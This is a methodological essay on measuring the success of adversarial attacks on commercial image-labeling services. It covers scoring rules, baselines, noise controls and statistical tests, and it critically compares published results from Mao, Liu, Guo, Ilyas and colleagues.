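Once the tester has a list of accepted labels for each class and a cut-off for each service, a short script can score every response. Mao and colleagues write a response P as a set of pairs (l, s), where l is a label and s is its score on a scale from 0 to 1. Class c matches P if and only if

∃ (l, s) ∈ P such that s > σ and l ∈ M_c.

A response matches if at least one accepted label scores above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, a response counts as a match whether "Baseball" scores 51% or 99%.

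The rule gives two measures of success:

- The *misclassification rate* is the share of adversarial examples sent whose original class, c_o, does not match the response.
- The *matching rate* is the share of adversarial examples sent whose target class, c_t, matches the response.

A timeout or an error message contains no label that could match the correct one, so a script will count it as a misclassification. The tester should resend failed requests and report separately how often the service responded successfully but returned no labels.

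### Which class "matched" refers to

The slides by Mao and colleagues define "matched" differently from their paper. On the slides, an image is matched if the response includes an accepted label for the *correct* class. Every image would then be either misclassified or matched, so the two rates would always sum to 100%.

The results rule this out, since the averages on the same slides (6% to 23% misclassified and 3% to 10% matched) add up to far less than 100%. The slides' definition is almost certainly a mistake, and testers should use the target class, as the paper does.

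The paper's definition can also count a failed attack as a success. The surrogate sets the target class, so if an attack fails to fool it, c_t equals c_o. If the service also labels the image correctly, that label matches c_t and raises the matching rate, even though the attack fooled neither model.

Mao and colleagues count 36,000 adversarial examples, exactly 180 settings times 200 images. Either every attack fooled the surrogate on every image, or the count includes attacks that failed to fool it. A tester should exclude images with c_t = c_o from the matching rate and report how many there were.

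### Why neither rate determines the other

A targeted attack on a labeling service can succeed without also being an untargeted success, because one response can contain both the original class and the target class. In the laboratory, a targeted success is always an untargeted success too. The table gives invented results for 200 altered images.

| | Target class matches | Target class does not match | Total |
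|---|---|---|---|
| Original class does not match | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Original class matches | 5 | 145 | 150 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The misclassification rate is 50/200, or 25%, and the matching rate is 12/200, or 6%. On five images, the service returned both the target class and the original class. These five count towards the matching rate but not the misclassification rate.

The two rates, 25% and 6%, cannot be used to work out how many images count towards both. With totals of 50 and 12, the number in the top left cell could be anything from 0 to 12. Here it is 3.5% of the images. That cell is the closest equivalent of a targeted success in the laboratory, since the service has both dropped the right label and returned the wrong one that the attack aimed for.

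(The rates are independent only in the sense that neither fixes the other. The outcomes can still be correlated. In the table, the target class matches 14% of the responses that lack the original class and only 3% of those that have it.)

The matching rate can even exceed the misclassification rate, which would be impossible in the laboratory. Mao and colleagues report averages of 9.7% for matching and 6.4% for misclassification on Alibaba's service. At least 3.3% of the altered images must therefore have matched the target class while still matching the original.

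The misclassification and matching rates are equal when there are only two classes and they exclude each other. Mao and colleagues also tested gender classification, where they took whichever of "male" and "female" had the higher score as the service's answer. If the surrogate labelled an altered picture of a man "female", an answer of "female" from the service counted as both misclassified and matched, and "male" counted as neither. The rates can differ if a service sometimes returns neither label, for example because it finds no face, since that response would count as misclassified but not matched.

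Since one of the two rates was redundant, Mao and colleagues instead calculated a separate error rate for each gender. They divided the number of misclassified male images by the number of male images sent, and did the same for female images. On Baidu, the rates averaged 11.7% for men and 6.9% for women, a difference that a single rate would have hidden.

### Subtracting the errors that were already there

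Some of the 50 misclassifications may not be caused by the attack. To find out, the tester scores the unaltered images with the same lists and cut-off. Suppose the service misclassifies 20 of the 200 unaltered images.

| | Altered image recognized | Altered image not recognized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image recognized | 146 | 34 | 180 |
| Unaltered image not recognized | 4 | 16 | 20 |
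| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Three different figures now describe the same attack:

- The raw misclassification rate is 50/200, or 25%.
- The rate among recognized images is 34/180, or 18.9%.
- The net rise is 25% minus the 10% that failed at the start, or 15 percentage points.

The raw rate includes 16 images that the service never recognized. The rate among recognized images excludes them and measures the risk to an image that the service currently gets right. The net rise measures how much worse the service does overall, so it also subtracts the four images that the service recognized only after the alteration. Such recoveries can happen because a small change can move a label's score from 49% to 51% as easily as the other way.

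All three are legitimate if the tester says which one they used. The rate among recognized images is probably the best main figure for an attack, but it requires results for each image. Tencent's accuracy in the test of four Chinese services fell from 47.0% to 24.7%, a net rise in errors of 22.3 percentage points. The share of recognized images on which the attack succeeded can't be calculated from those totals alone. It could be anywhere from 47%, if no wrong label became correct, to 100%, if every image labeled correctly after the attack had been wrong before it.

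Real baselines can be poor even for easy pictures. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, sent 100 unaltered ImageNet pictures of cats to four services and checked whether the top label was correct. Amazon was right on 99, Google and Clarifai on 97 each, and Microsoft on 58. An attack that left the pictures unchanged would have scored 42% on Microsoft's service. Microsoft was right on 98 of 100 pictures of other animals, so the problem may have been its label for cats rather than its ability to recognize animals.

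#### Keeping only the images that the service recognizes

Some researchers exclude images that the API already mislabels before the attack. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) describes a test on 500 random images that Google had labeled correctly, and *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* used 100 images chosen the same way. With this filter, the raw rate equals the rate among recognized images.

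The filter is simple and mostly sound, but it can slightly inflate the attack's success rate. Suppose the service's scores vary slightly between requests, and ten images score so close to the cut-off that they pass only half the time. About five would get through the filter, and two or three of those would fail on the next request even if nobody altered them. The tester can check for this by sending the selected images a second time without altering them.

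Filtering also gives each service its own set of images. If one service recognizes 190 images and another recognizes 120, the second service's 120 are probably the easier ones. To compare the two, the tester should use only images that both recognize, though the results then apply to fairly easy images.

#### The baseline for the target class

The matching rate also needs a baseline, because an unaltered photograph may already show the target class, or its original class and the target class may share an accepted label. If the target class matches the responses to 4 of the 200 unaltered images, the baseline is 2%, and the 6% matching rate after the attack is a net rise of 4 percentage points. The tester could instead exclude those four images. If all four still match after the alteration, the attack has produced 8 new matches among the other 196 images, or 4.1%.

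This baseline has to be recalculated for each attack because the surrogate may assign a different class each time. A picture of a baseball might have "engine" as its target in one setting and "basketball" in the next. The saved responses to the unaltered images can be reused for every attack, so recalculating the baseline requires no extra queries.

### Controls

The clean baseline shows how many errors appeared after the alteration. Some of them may have causes other than the alteration's adversarial design, such as a change in the service, the way the tester saved the files, or the mere presence of noise.

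#### Sending unchanged images again

The simplest control is to send the unaltered images twice, because any difference between the two sets of results can't come from an attack. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that companies do not adequately tell developers how these services change over time. A baseline from March may therefore be out of date for altered images sent in June.

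Unaltered and altered images are best mixed at random within the same session, so that a change in the service affects both. If 3 of 200 images switch between recognized and unrecognized when the same files are sent again, a difference of one or two images between attacks is not evidence that either attack works better.

#### Giving both sets the same processing

An attack program often crops and shrinks a photograph to fit the surrogate, alters it, and saves it in a new format. If the tester compares the result with the original full-size file, the measured effect includes the cropping, shrinking and compression.

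Ordinary image processing can be enough to change the labels. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that rotation alone made Google's labels inconsistent. After the rotated images were preprocessed, the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals.

The tester should run each unaltered image through the attack program with the alteration size set to zero and use the output as the baseline. The tester should also measure the alteration in the final files, since rounding and JPEG compression can change its size.

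#### Sending random noise of the same size

Random noise alone can completely change the labels these services return. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They changed 5% of the values at first, then increased the share in steps of 5 points until Google's labels were completely different from the originals. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. For a picture of a gazelle, the original labels included Mammal (92%), Gazelle (91%) and Antelope (83%). With 10% noise, Google returned only Ecosystem, Leaf, Forest and Flower.

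Two years later, Goodman and Wei got success rates of about 100% with Gaussian or impulse noise on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, though not on Amazon. Their impulse noise changed no more than 4% of the values. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was wrong, which is much easier to achieve than changing every label.

Both kinds of noise were clearly visible, and impulse noise changes individual pixel values much more than a typical adversarial example does. A fair control has to be the same size as the attack, and that size depends on the norm used to measure it. In a 512 × 512 color image, changing one pixel value by 0.1 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of 0.1. Changing all 786,432 values by 0.1 gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of about 89.

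Mao and colleagues found that the misclassification rate correlated more strongly with the ℓ2 norm (above 0.8) than with the ℓ∞ norm (at most 0.41). Noise that matches an attack only in ℓ∞ could therefore be far stronger or weaker than the attack.

One way to match both norms is to flip the sign of each pixel change in the attack at random. This destroys the attack's pattern but moves every value as far as before, so both norms stay the same, apart from the effect of values that hit the limits of black or white. The tester can then score the noisy image against the same original and target classes as the adversarial example.

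The random changes that Mao and colleagues tried come close to such a control, although they were meant to test the effect of the ℓ2 norm. Each change moved every pixel value by 0.1, and the researchers drew a new one up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. The misclassification rate was 39.1% on Google and 36.7% on Baidu, and on all four services the rate was higher than the average for the real attack algorithms.

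That average includes attacks with much smaller ℓ2 norms, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. FGSM is a better comparison because it is a one-step attack that also moves nearly every value by the full 0.1. The regressions imply a rate on Google of about 31% for FGSM with a basic ResNet surrogate and about 45% with a VGG-16 surrogate. The result for random changes lies between these rates, so only the VGG-16 rate is good evidence that the surrogate's guidance helped. Even the random changes had some guidance, because Mao and colleagues redrew those that did not fool the surrogate. A control without guidance would use the first draw.

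The random-noise baseline should also get as many attempts as the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) defines a "random attack success rate" by drawing about as many random alterations as the attack makes queries, and counting a success if any of them works. One draw is enough for a transfer attack that sends one image, but a query-based attack should be compared with many. If each draw has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 draws succeeds is 63%.

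*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends 10,000 or more random draws per image. That number is reasonable for a local model, but testing 200 images on a cloud service would take at least two million paid requests.

Suppose that, in the running example, the service fails on 34 of the 200 noisy images, or 17%. It failed on 10% of the unaltered images and 25% of the adversarial examples. Noise of the same size accounts for 7 points of that 15-point increase, and the attack's particular pattern accounts for the other 8. The customer still faces the full 25% failure rate on adversarial examples, but crediting the algorithm with all 15 points would overstate its effect.

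### How much could be chance

A different set of 200 images could easily have moved the result by several percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p̂ of n images is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 50 of 200 images, this gives 19.0% to 31.0%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 test items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

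(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 50 matches in 200, the Wilson interval is about 19.5% to 31.4%, close to what the usual formula gives. The choice of formula matters more for small rates. For 12 matches in 200, the usual formula gives 2.7% to 9.3% and the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 10.2%. If there are no matches, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

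These intervals account only for the random choice of test images, not for mistakes in the lists of accepted labels. Using a strict list instead of a lenient one can easily change the rate by more than six points.

#### Comparing results on the same images

It would be wrong to compare the unaltered and altered results as if they came from two separate sets of pictures. A standard test for paired yes-or-no results, the McNemar test, uses only the images whose result changed. In the example these are the 34 losses and the 4 recoveries. If the alteration had no systematic effect, losses and recoveries would be equally likely. The test statistic is

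z = (34 − 4) / √(34 + 4) = 4.87,

which chance alone would produce about once in a million tests. The 146 images that stayed recognized and the 16 that stayed unrecognized do not enter into it.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. It recommends against the traditional exact version, which too often misses real differences. The "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, never exceeded its 5% false-positive limit and was almost as sensitive as the simple formula above.

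Pairing also gives a narrower interval for the net rise. With b losses and c recoveries, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 2.9 points here. The approximate 95% interval is 9.3 to 20.7 points, compared with 7.7 to 22.3 if the two sets are treated as unrelated.

The same test can compare an attack with noise. If 22 images fail only under the attack and 6 fail only under noise, the mid-p value is about 0.002, which is fairly strong evidence that the attack causes more failures than noise.

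#### When the results are not independent

Mao and colleagues say their 36,000 adversarial examples make their conclusions "statistically adequate". But the examples come from only 200 photographs, each attacked in 180 settings. If a picture of a microphone is easy to disrupt in one setting, it is probably easy to disrupt in most of the others.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that, for language models, pooling several answers to one question as if they were answers to separate questions breaks the independence assumption behind the standard error. For a rate of 25%, 36,000 independent images would give an interval of about half a percentage point either way. If each image behaved identically in every setting, the correct interval would be that for 200 images, about 6 percentage points either way. The actual interval is somewhere between these two.

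The shared photographs are less of a problem for comparing attacks, and can even help, because every attack is tested on the same easy and hard pictures. They mainly limit how well a service's average rate generalizes to other pictures.

Results for images of the same class may also be correlated, because the images share a list of accepted labels. If the list for "engine" is wrong, all 20 engine images may be scored incorrectly. Clustered standard errors account for correlation within each group. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. For an attack test with 20 images per class and a correlation of 0.1 within classes, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7. The 25% rate would then have an interval of roughly 15% to 35%.

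Ten classes are very few for this method. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small when data were scarce, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals. Using more classes with fewer images in each would be better, though it would require more lists.

#### Comparing many attacks

Mao and colleagues tested nine attack algorithms, which can be compared in 36 pairs. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of runs, instead of the intended 5%.

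The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced the false-positive rate to 4% in the simulation. For 36 pairs the threshold becomes 0.0014, so a p-value of 0.002 would no longer be significant.

A mixed-effects model can handle many attacks and related images at once by estimating a separate effect for each attack, class and image. The image effect is essential because without it the model can lose most of the precision that comes from pairing. This happened when Mandujano Reyes first fitted such a model to real data, with an effect for each subject but not for each question.

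### What to report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* comes with a checklist and a warning not to follow it mindlessly, since a test can satisfy every item and still be worthless. The same goes for this one, which is for attacks on labeling services:

- **Requests:** the service, the specific call, the dates, the request settings, and the numbers of failed requests and empty responses.
- **Scoring rules:** the accepted labels for every class, and the cut-off with the method used to choose it.
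- **Attack:** the algorithm and all its settings, the surrogate, and the size of the alteration in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, measured in the files sent.
- **Target classes:** where they came from, and how many altered images failed to fool the surrogate.
- **Counts:** both four-cell tables, with numbers of images and not only percentages.
- **Baselines:** the unaltered images scored against the original classes and against each attack's target classes.
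- **Controls:** the results for resent images and for noise, and confirmation that all images went through the same processing.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each main rate, paired tests for comparisons, the way the analysis handled repeated images and shared classes, and the number of comparisons made.
- **Several attacks:** the share of images on which at least one attack succeeded, as well as each attack's own rate. If nine attacks each had a try, the noise control needs nine draws.
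- **Raw data:** the full response to every image, so that others can apply a different list or cut-off.

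## What published tests counted as success, and what they found

Published success rates for attacks on labeling services range from 2% to about 100%. The tests used different attacks, services and images, and also different rules for success, so most of these figures can't be compared.

### Judging the labels by eye

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai 400 altered images, made by applying four attacks to each of 100 photographs. Two attacks were untargeted and two were targeted. In each pair, one attack used a single surrogate, VGG-16, and the other used four surrogates together. The paper gives percentages only for the targeted attacks.

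| Surrogates | Labels irrelevant to the true class | Labels close to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four together | 76% | 18% |

For the untargeted attacks, they write only that most of the images fooled Clarifai.

The paper doesn't define "irrelevant" or "close", and the definitions affect which attacks count as successes. An image of a monkey altered towards "bee eater", a kind of bird, was labelled ornithology, avian, beak, wing and feather. An image of a sheepdog altered towards "abaya", a kind of robe, was labelled veil, spirituality, religion, people and illustration. Both sets of labels are arguably close to their targets, but exact matching would count both attacks as failures because none of the ten labels names the target.

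The attack using four surrogates also altered the images more than the one using VGG-16 alone. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the root-mean-square change averaged 30.7 for the four surrogates and 23.6 for VGG-16, a difference of about 30%. Some of the rise from 57% to 76% may therefore come from stronger alterations. They are less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because in the paper's laboratory tests, making larger changes with a single surrogate did not make other models more likely to return the target class.

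In laboratory tests of the same images, the other four models gave the target class to only 1% to 2% of the VGG-16 images, about the same rate as on Clarifai. The fifth model gave it to 38% of the images made with four surrogates, roughly twice the Clarifai rate, although the laboratory rule for success was stricter.

### Removing the first three labels

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a query-based attack called SimBA on Google Cloud Vision. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the three labels Google had ranked highest for the original image. SimBA did this for 70% of 50 random images within 5,000 queries each.

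Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, applied the same rule to another 50 random images and reported a success rate of 84%. Their attack needed 314 queries on average, excluding the images on which it failed.

This rule needs no test-set class or equivalence dictionary, because it compares the service's response only with its earlier response. The clean baseline is zero if the service gives the same answer twice. But the rule measures whether the labels changed, and the new labels could be as correct as the old ones.

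Guo and colleagues print Google's responses to a picture of camera equipment before and after their attack:

| Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|
| Camera Accessory 87% | Weapon 94% |
| Product 82% | Gun 94% |
| Hardware 67% | Firearm 76% |
| Optical Instrument 66% | Air Gun 65% |
| Camera Lens 61% | Trigger 63% |
| Gun 61% | Optical Instrument 59% |
| Product 58% | Airsoft Gun 58% |
| Weapon 53% | Rifle 51% |

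The attack removed "Camera Accessory", "Product" and "Hardware", so it succeeded under their rule. Two of those labels give little information about what the picture shows. The more informative label "Optical Instrument" lost only seven points and remained. The original response already included "Gun" and "Weapon", so a tester who scored this as a targeted attack towards "gun" would find a match before the attack began.

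The difference between 70% and 84% is weak evidence that the second attack is better. With 50 images each, the Wilson intervals are about 56% to 81% and 71% to 92%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The researchers also used different images, and Li and colleagues capped the change to any pixel value at 16/255, while Guo and colleagues report no such cap for their Google test.

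The samples were small partly because of the cost of queries. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so attacking one image with 5,000 queries cost $7.50. Guo and colleagues estimated that some competing attacks would cost up to $150 per image, so they compared SimBA with only one other attack, LFBA.

LFBA succeeded on 25% of images within the same number of queries, but under a different test of success. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration. Guo and colleagues therefore counted LFBA as successful once its alteration was no larger than the largest one in any successful SimBA run. This threshold favors LFBA, so it probably doesn't explain SimBA's higher success rate.

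### Demonstrations on single pictures

Several well-known attacks on Google come with examples and no success rate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, altered a picture of a rifle that Google had labeled "weapon" and "firearm", among other things. Their attack tried to lower

F*(x) = the highest score of any returned label similar in meaning to "gun".

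Ilyas and colleagues say they were not interested in an attack that only turns "tabby cat" into "persian cat". Their criterion is very close to the measure that Mao and colleagues defined five years later. If the gun-like labels are the accepted labels, that measure counts an image as misclassified exactly when F*(x) is at or below the cut-off σ. But Ilyas and colleagues did not publish a list of gun-like labels or set a cut-off.

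In their 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues used a stricter rule than Mao and colleagues for the altered image of skiers that Google labeled "dog". Their algorithm stops only when the target class has the highest score and the alteration is within the size limit. Mao and colleagues' rule would have counted "dog" as a match at any rank, provided it scored above the cut-off.

The 2018 paper also shows how easy it is to mix rates from different settings. Ilyas and colleagues contrast the 18% that Liu and colleagues reported on Clarifai with their own rates of 94% and over 99%. They measured their own rates on an ImageNet model with 1,000 known classes, and counted an attack as successful when the model classified the image as the target class. The 18% comes from a commercial service with an unknown vocabulary, where a person judged whether the labels were close enough. Ilyas and colleagues' evidence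 for targeted attacks on a commercial service was a single picture.

Brunner and colleagues used an attack that, like LFBA, starts from an image that already has the desired label. In the laboratory, they counted it as successful if the ℓ2 distance from the original fell below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every pixel value in a 299 × 299 color image by 0.05. On Google, they chose a condition for each picture, such as "bear" appearing in the top label. An attack of this kind can work with any yes-or-no condition, so the tester can choose an easy one.

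A single success proves that an attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would work, especially if the researchers chose the picture themselves.

### The same responses under different rules

Suppose a service returns these labels for a picture of a dog, before and after an attack:

| Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|
| Dog 95% | Grass 88% |
| Dog breed 93% | Dog 85% |
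| Retriever 90% | Leash 74% |
| Grass 80% | Mammal 72% |
| Leash 70% | Retriever 55% |

The next table shows the scores for this invented example and the real camera example from Guo and colleagues. The correct classes are "dog" and "camera lens". For the dog, the strict list of accepted labels contains "Dog", "Dog breed" and "Retriever", and the lenient list adds "Mammal". For the camera, the strict list contains only "Camera Lens", and the lenient list adds "Camera Accessory" and "Optical Instrument".

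| Rule for success | Dog | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| The first label changed | Success | Success |
| The original first three labels are all gone | Failure | Success |
| Every original label is gone | Failure | Failure |
| No accepted label is in the first five | Failure | Success |
| No accepted label scores above 50%, strict list | Failure | Success |
| No accepted label scores above 50%, lenient list | Failure | Failure |

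The attack on the dog image succeeds only under the weakest rule. The service still returns "Dog" at 85%, and "Grass" was already a correct label. Most customers would say the attack failed, though a customer who uses only the first label would disagree. Raising the cut-off to 90% would also make the attack count as a success, because "Dog" has fallen from 95% to 85%.

The camera is harder to judge. The service no longer returns the most specific correct label and has added several wrong ones, but it still returns one broad correct label. A customer would find the picture by searching for optical instruments but not by searching for lenses.

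Three of the rules can be ranked by strictness. If every original label is gone, the first three are gone too, and if the first three are gone, the first label has changed (assuming the service returns any labels). On the same set of responses, the success rate under a weaker rule is therefore at least as high as under a stricter one. The attack by Li and colleagues would have scored at least 84% if they had only required the first label to change.

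Rules that use accepted labels do not fit this order. An attack can remove the first three labels and leave a correct fourth one, or remove the only correct label and leave two vague ones at the top.

### Which published rates can be compared

The table lists tests with different rules. Where a paper reports several attacks or services, it gives the range.

| Test | Service | Rule for success | Photographs | Result |
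|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai | Labels irrelevant to the true class, by eye | 100 | 57% to 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai | Labels close to the target, by eye | 100 | 2% to 18% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Google | Every original label gone | 100 | 100%, with up to 35% noise |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 | Google | Lower scores for gun-like labels | 1 | An example |
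| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Google | "Dog" ranked first | 1 | An example |
| Guo and colleagues | Google | Original first three labels gone | 50 | 70% |
| Li and colleagues | Google | Original first three labels gone | 50 | 84% |
| Mao and colleagues | Four services | No accepted label above the cut-off | 200 | 6.4% to 23.2% |

The 70% and 84% rates are the only two in this table that come from different papers but were measured on the same service under the same success rule. They are still only roughly comparable, for the reasons above.

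In the table, Clarifai's 76% counts responses that looked irrelevant to a person, while Google's 70% counts responses that lost three particular labels, so the two figures don't show that Clarifai was more vulnerable. Google's rates of 84%, reported in 2020, and 23.2%, reported in 2022, come from different kinds of attack. The 84% comes from an attack that could adjust each image over hundreds of queries. The 23.2% is an average over many transfer attacks, each of which had one try per image, so the lower rate doesn't show that Google became more secure.

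The tests also differed in how much they altered the images. Li and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, or 0.063, and the root-mean-square change cannot exceed the largest single change. For the images that Liu and colleagues made with four surrogates, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.12, nearly twice that limit.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested image-label APIs from Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and Tencent. Its results are easier to interpret than most because it reports accuracy on unaltered images. However, readers can compare its rates with another paper's only if both used the same images and accepted the same labels.

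The safest comparisons are therefore between attacks tested in the same paper, on the same images and under the same rule for success. The study by Mao and colleagues has by far the most of these comparisons.

### The largest test

To test Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, Mao and colleagues randomly sampled 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. They altered each of the 200 photographs under 180 settings, producing 36,000 adversarial examples.

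A setting is a combination of a surrogate and an attack algorithm. Most of the surrogates were ResNets, which came in three depths, with three kinds of training data, and with or without pretraining on the whole of ImageNet. Pairing each of these 18 ResNets with nine attack algorithms gives 162 settings. The other 18 settings used Inception and VGG surrogates.

The surrogates learned only the ten chosen classes, so the target class of an altered image was always one of those ten. No pixel value could change by more than 0.1. The researchers note that this sometimes left mild visible noise, and they describe their experiments as a "stress test".

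Their gender test used 200 photographs of faces. Google took no part because it does not offer this function.

The table gives each service's average for the 162 ResNet settings, along with the results for random changes that fooled the surrogate.

| Measure | Google | Baidu | Amazon | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 23.2% | 19.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Matching rate | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 9.7% |
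| Misclassification rate, random changes | 39.1% | 36.7% | 16.5% | 25.4% |
| Men classified as women | – | 11.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Women classified as men | – | 6.9% | 2.8% | 8.2% |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. Baidu has the second-highest misclassification rate but the lowest matching rate. Alibaba has the lowest misclassification rate, but its matching rate is almost as high as Google's. In the gender test, Baidu makes the most errors on men and Alibaba the most on women.

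Mao and colleagues conclude that no machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) system is best against every kind of attack. They also warn that "readers are discouraged to compare the MLaaS systems" on the basis of these results. The warning is right, though the paper itself gives p-values for the differences between services.

Those p-values make the ranking look more certain than it is. The standard error for each service's misclassification rate is only 0.4 points because the regression treats every setting as a separate observation, even though all the settings use the same 200 photographs. Accounting for the choice of photographs, the standard error for Google could be as high as 3 points. With different photographs, the 4-point gap between Google and Baidu might disappear. The 16-point gap between Google and Amazon would probably remain, though it could come from the lists or the cut-offs.

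The gender results avoid the dictionary problem, since there are only two answers and both have obvious equivalents. This makes them the cleaner measurement, but they share the next problem.

### How much of each rate is ordinary error

Mao and colleagues find that every service's average rate is significantly above zero and conclude that all the attacks have a real effect.

An attack that had no effect could pass this test. Suppose a service misclassifies 10 of the 200 unaltered images and the alterations change none of its answers. Each of the 162 settings would then record a misclassification rate of 5%. Because the rate would not vary between settings, the 5% average would be above zero at the highest possible level of significance.

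The attack results should be compared with each service's accuracy on unaltered images. The paper plots that accuracy, which the researchers used to choose the cut-offs, but it doesn't subtract the errors on unaltered images from the attack results. It also doesn't mention removing seed images that a service already got wrong.

The results for individual attack algorithms give some idea of how large the ordinary error might be. The table shows averages over the four services, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

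| Attack algorithm | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| FGSM | 21.2% | 8.8% |
| PGD | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| LLC | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| RFGSM | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| UAP | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| CW2 | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| BLB | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepFool | 8.9% | 8.2% |

CW2, BLB and DeepFool each search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and all three have misclassification rates of about 9%. Mao and colleagues call the transferability of such small changes "trivial", naming BLB and CW. If they are right, most of the 9% must have another cause, probably ordinary error.

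If each algorithm has the same effect on every service, the regression implies that these small changes led to misclassification rates of about 18% on Google, 14% on Baidu, and 2% or less on Amazon and Alibaba. Most of the difference in misclassification rates between the services would then have existed before any attack.

The paper describes the services as similarly accurate on unaltered images. Alibaba misclassified only 6.4% of altered images on average, so its error rate on unaltered images is unlikely to be much higher than that. If Google's is similar, the alterations caused most of its 23.2% error rate on altered images.

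These two lines of evidence conflict. Perhaps the accuracies are less similar than described, or perhaps Google and Baidu are sensitive even to tiny changes or to the way the attack program saved the files. Scoring the 200 unaltered images separately for each service would help settle the question, and it would require no new queries because the researchers already had those responses when they made their dictionaries.

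Even that baseline would be slightly too favorable to the services, because the researchers fitted both the accepted labels and the cut-offs to the same seed images.

The missing baseline also weakens a finding about difficult images. Mao and colleagues report that attacks transfer better when they start from photographs that the surrogate already misclassifies, and suggest that such images lie closer to the boundary between classes. A simpler explanation is that the services also misclassify some of these photographs without any alteration. The researchers recommend keeping a pool of hard images for security tests. A tester who does this should first remove the images that the service misclassifies before they are altered.

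### Which conclusions survive

Differences between attacks on the same service are much safer to rely on. Every attack started from the same 200 images, so the services' errors on the unaltered images cancel when the tester subtracts one attack's misclassification rate from another's. FGSM's rate, for example, is 12 points higher than CW2's.

The gap may be due to the size of the changes each algorithm makes. CW2 looks for a small change, while FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 0.1. Mao and colleagues found that ranking the algorithms by ℓ2 norm gives roughly the same order as ranking them by misclassification rate. They caution that their results apply only to the settings they chose. A version of CW2 set to make larger changes might do better.

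They also conclude that single-step algorithms transfer better than iterative ones, because FGSM beats its iterative version, PGD, by 7 points and Step-LLC beats its iterative version, LLC, by about 8. These comparisons are also still valid without the missing baseline. But the advantage does not extend to every single-step attack, since RFGSM, which takes one gradient step after a random change, does no better than PGD.

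Mao and colleagues infer from these results that the gradient at the original image (the direction in which small changes most affect the surrogate's answer) is probably the information that transfers best. Their own experiment with random changes makes this doubtful. Those changes used no gradient, yet they caused more errors than FGSM did with ResNet surrogates, though fewer than FGSM did with VGG-16.

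The finding that ℓ2 norm predicts success better than ℓ∞ norm holds up well, because subtracting the same baseline from all of a service's success rates does not change their correlation with either norm. The experiment with random changes also supports the finding, since those changes had the largest ℓ2 norm possible for their ℓ∞ norm.

Some effects of the surrogate also remain, at least for these photographs. VGG-16 produced a misclassification rate 7.8 points higher than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. The depth of the ResNet surrogates made almost no difference. Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. Effects this small could easily change with a different set of ten classes.

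#### Whether targeted attacks transfer

Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks from a single surrogate almost never transferred, but that attacks from several surrogates together often did. On Clarifai, the latter transferred 18% of the time. Mao and colleagues leave out this second finding when they cite Liu and colleagues for the claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer, which they present their own matching rates as contradicting.

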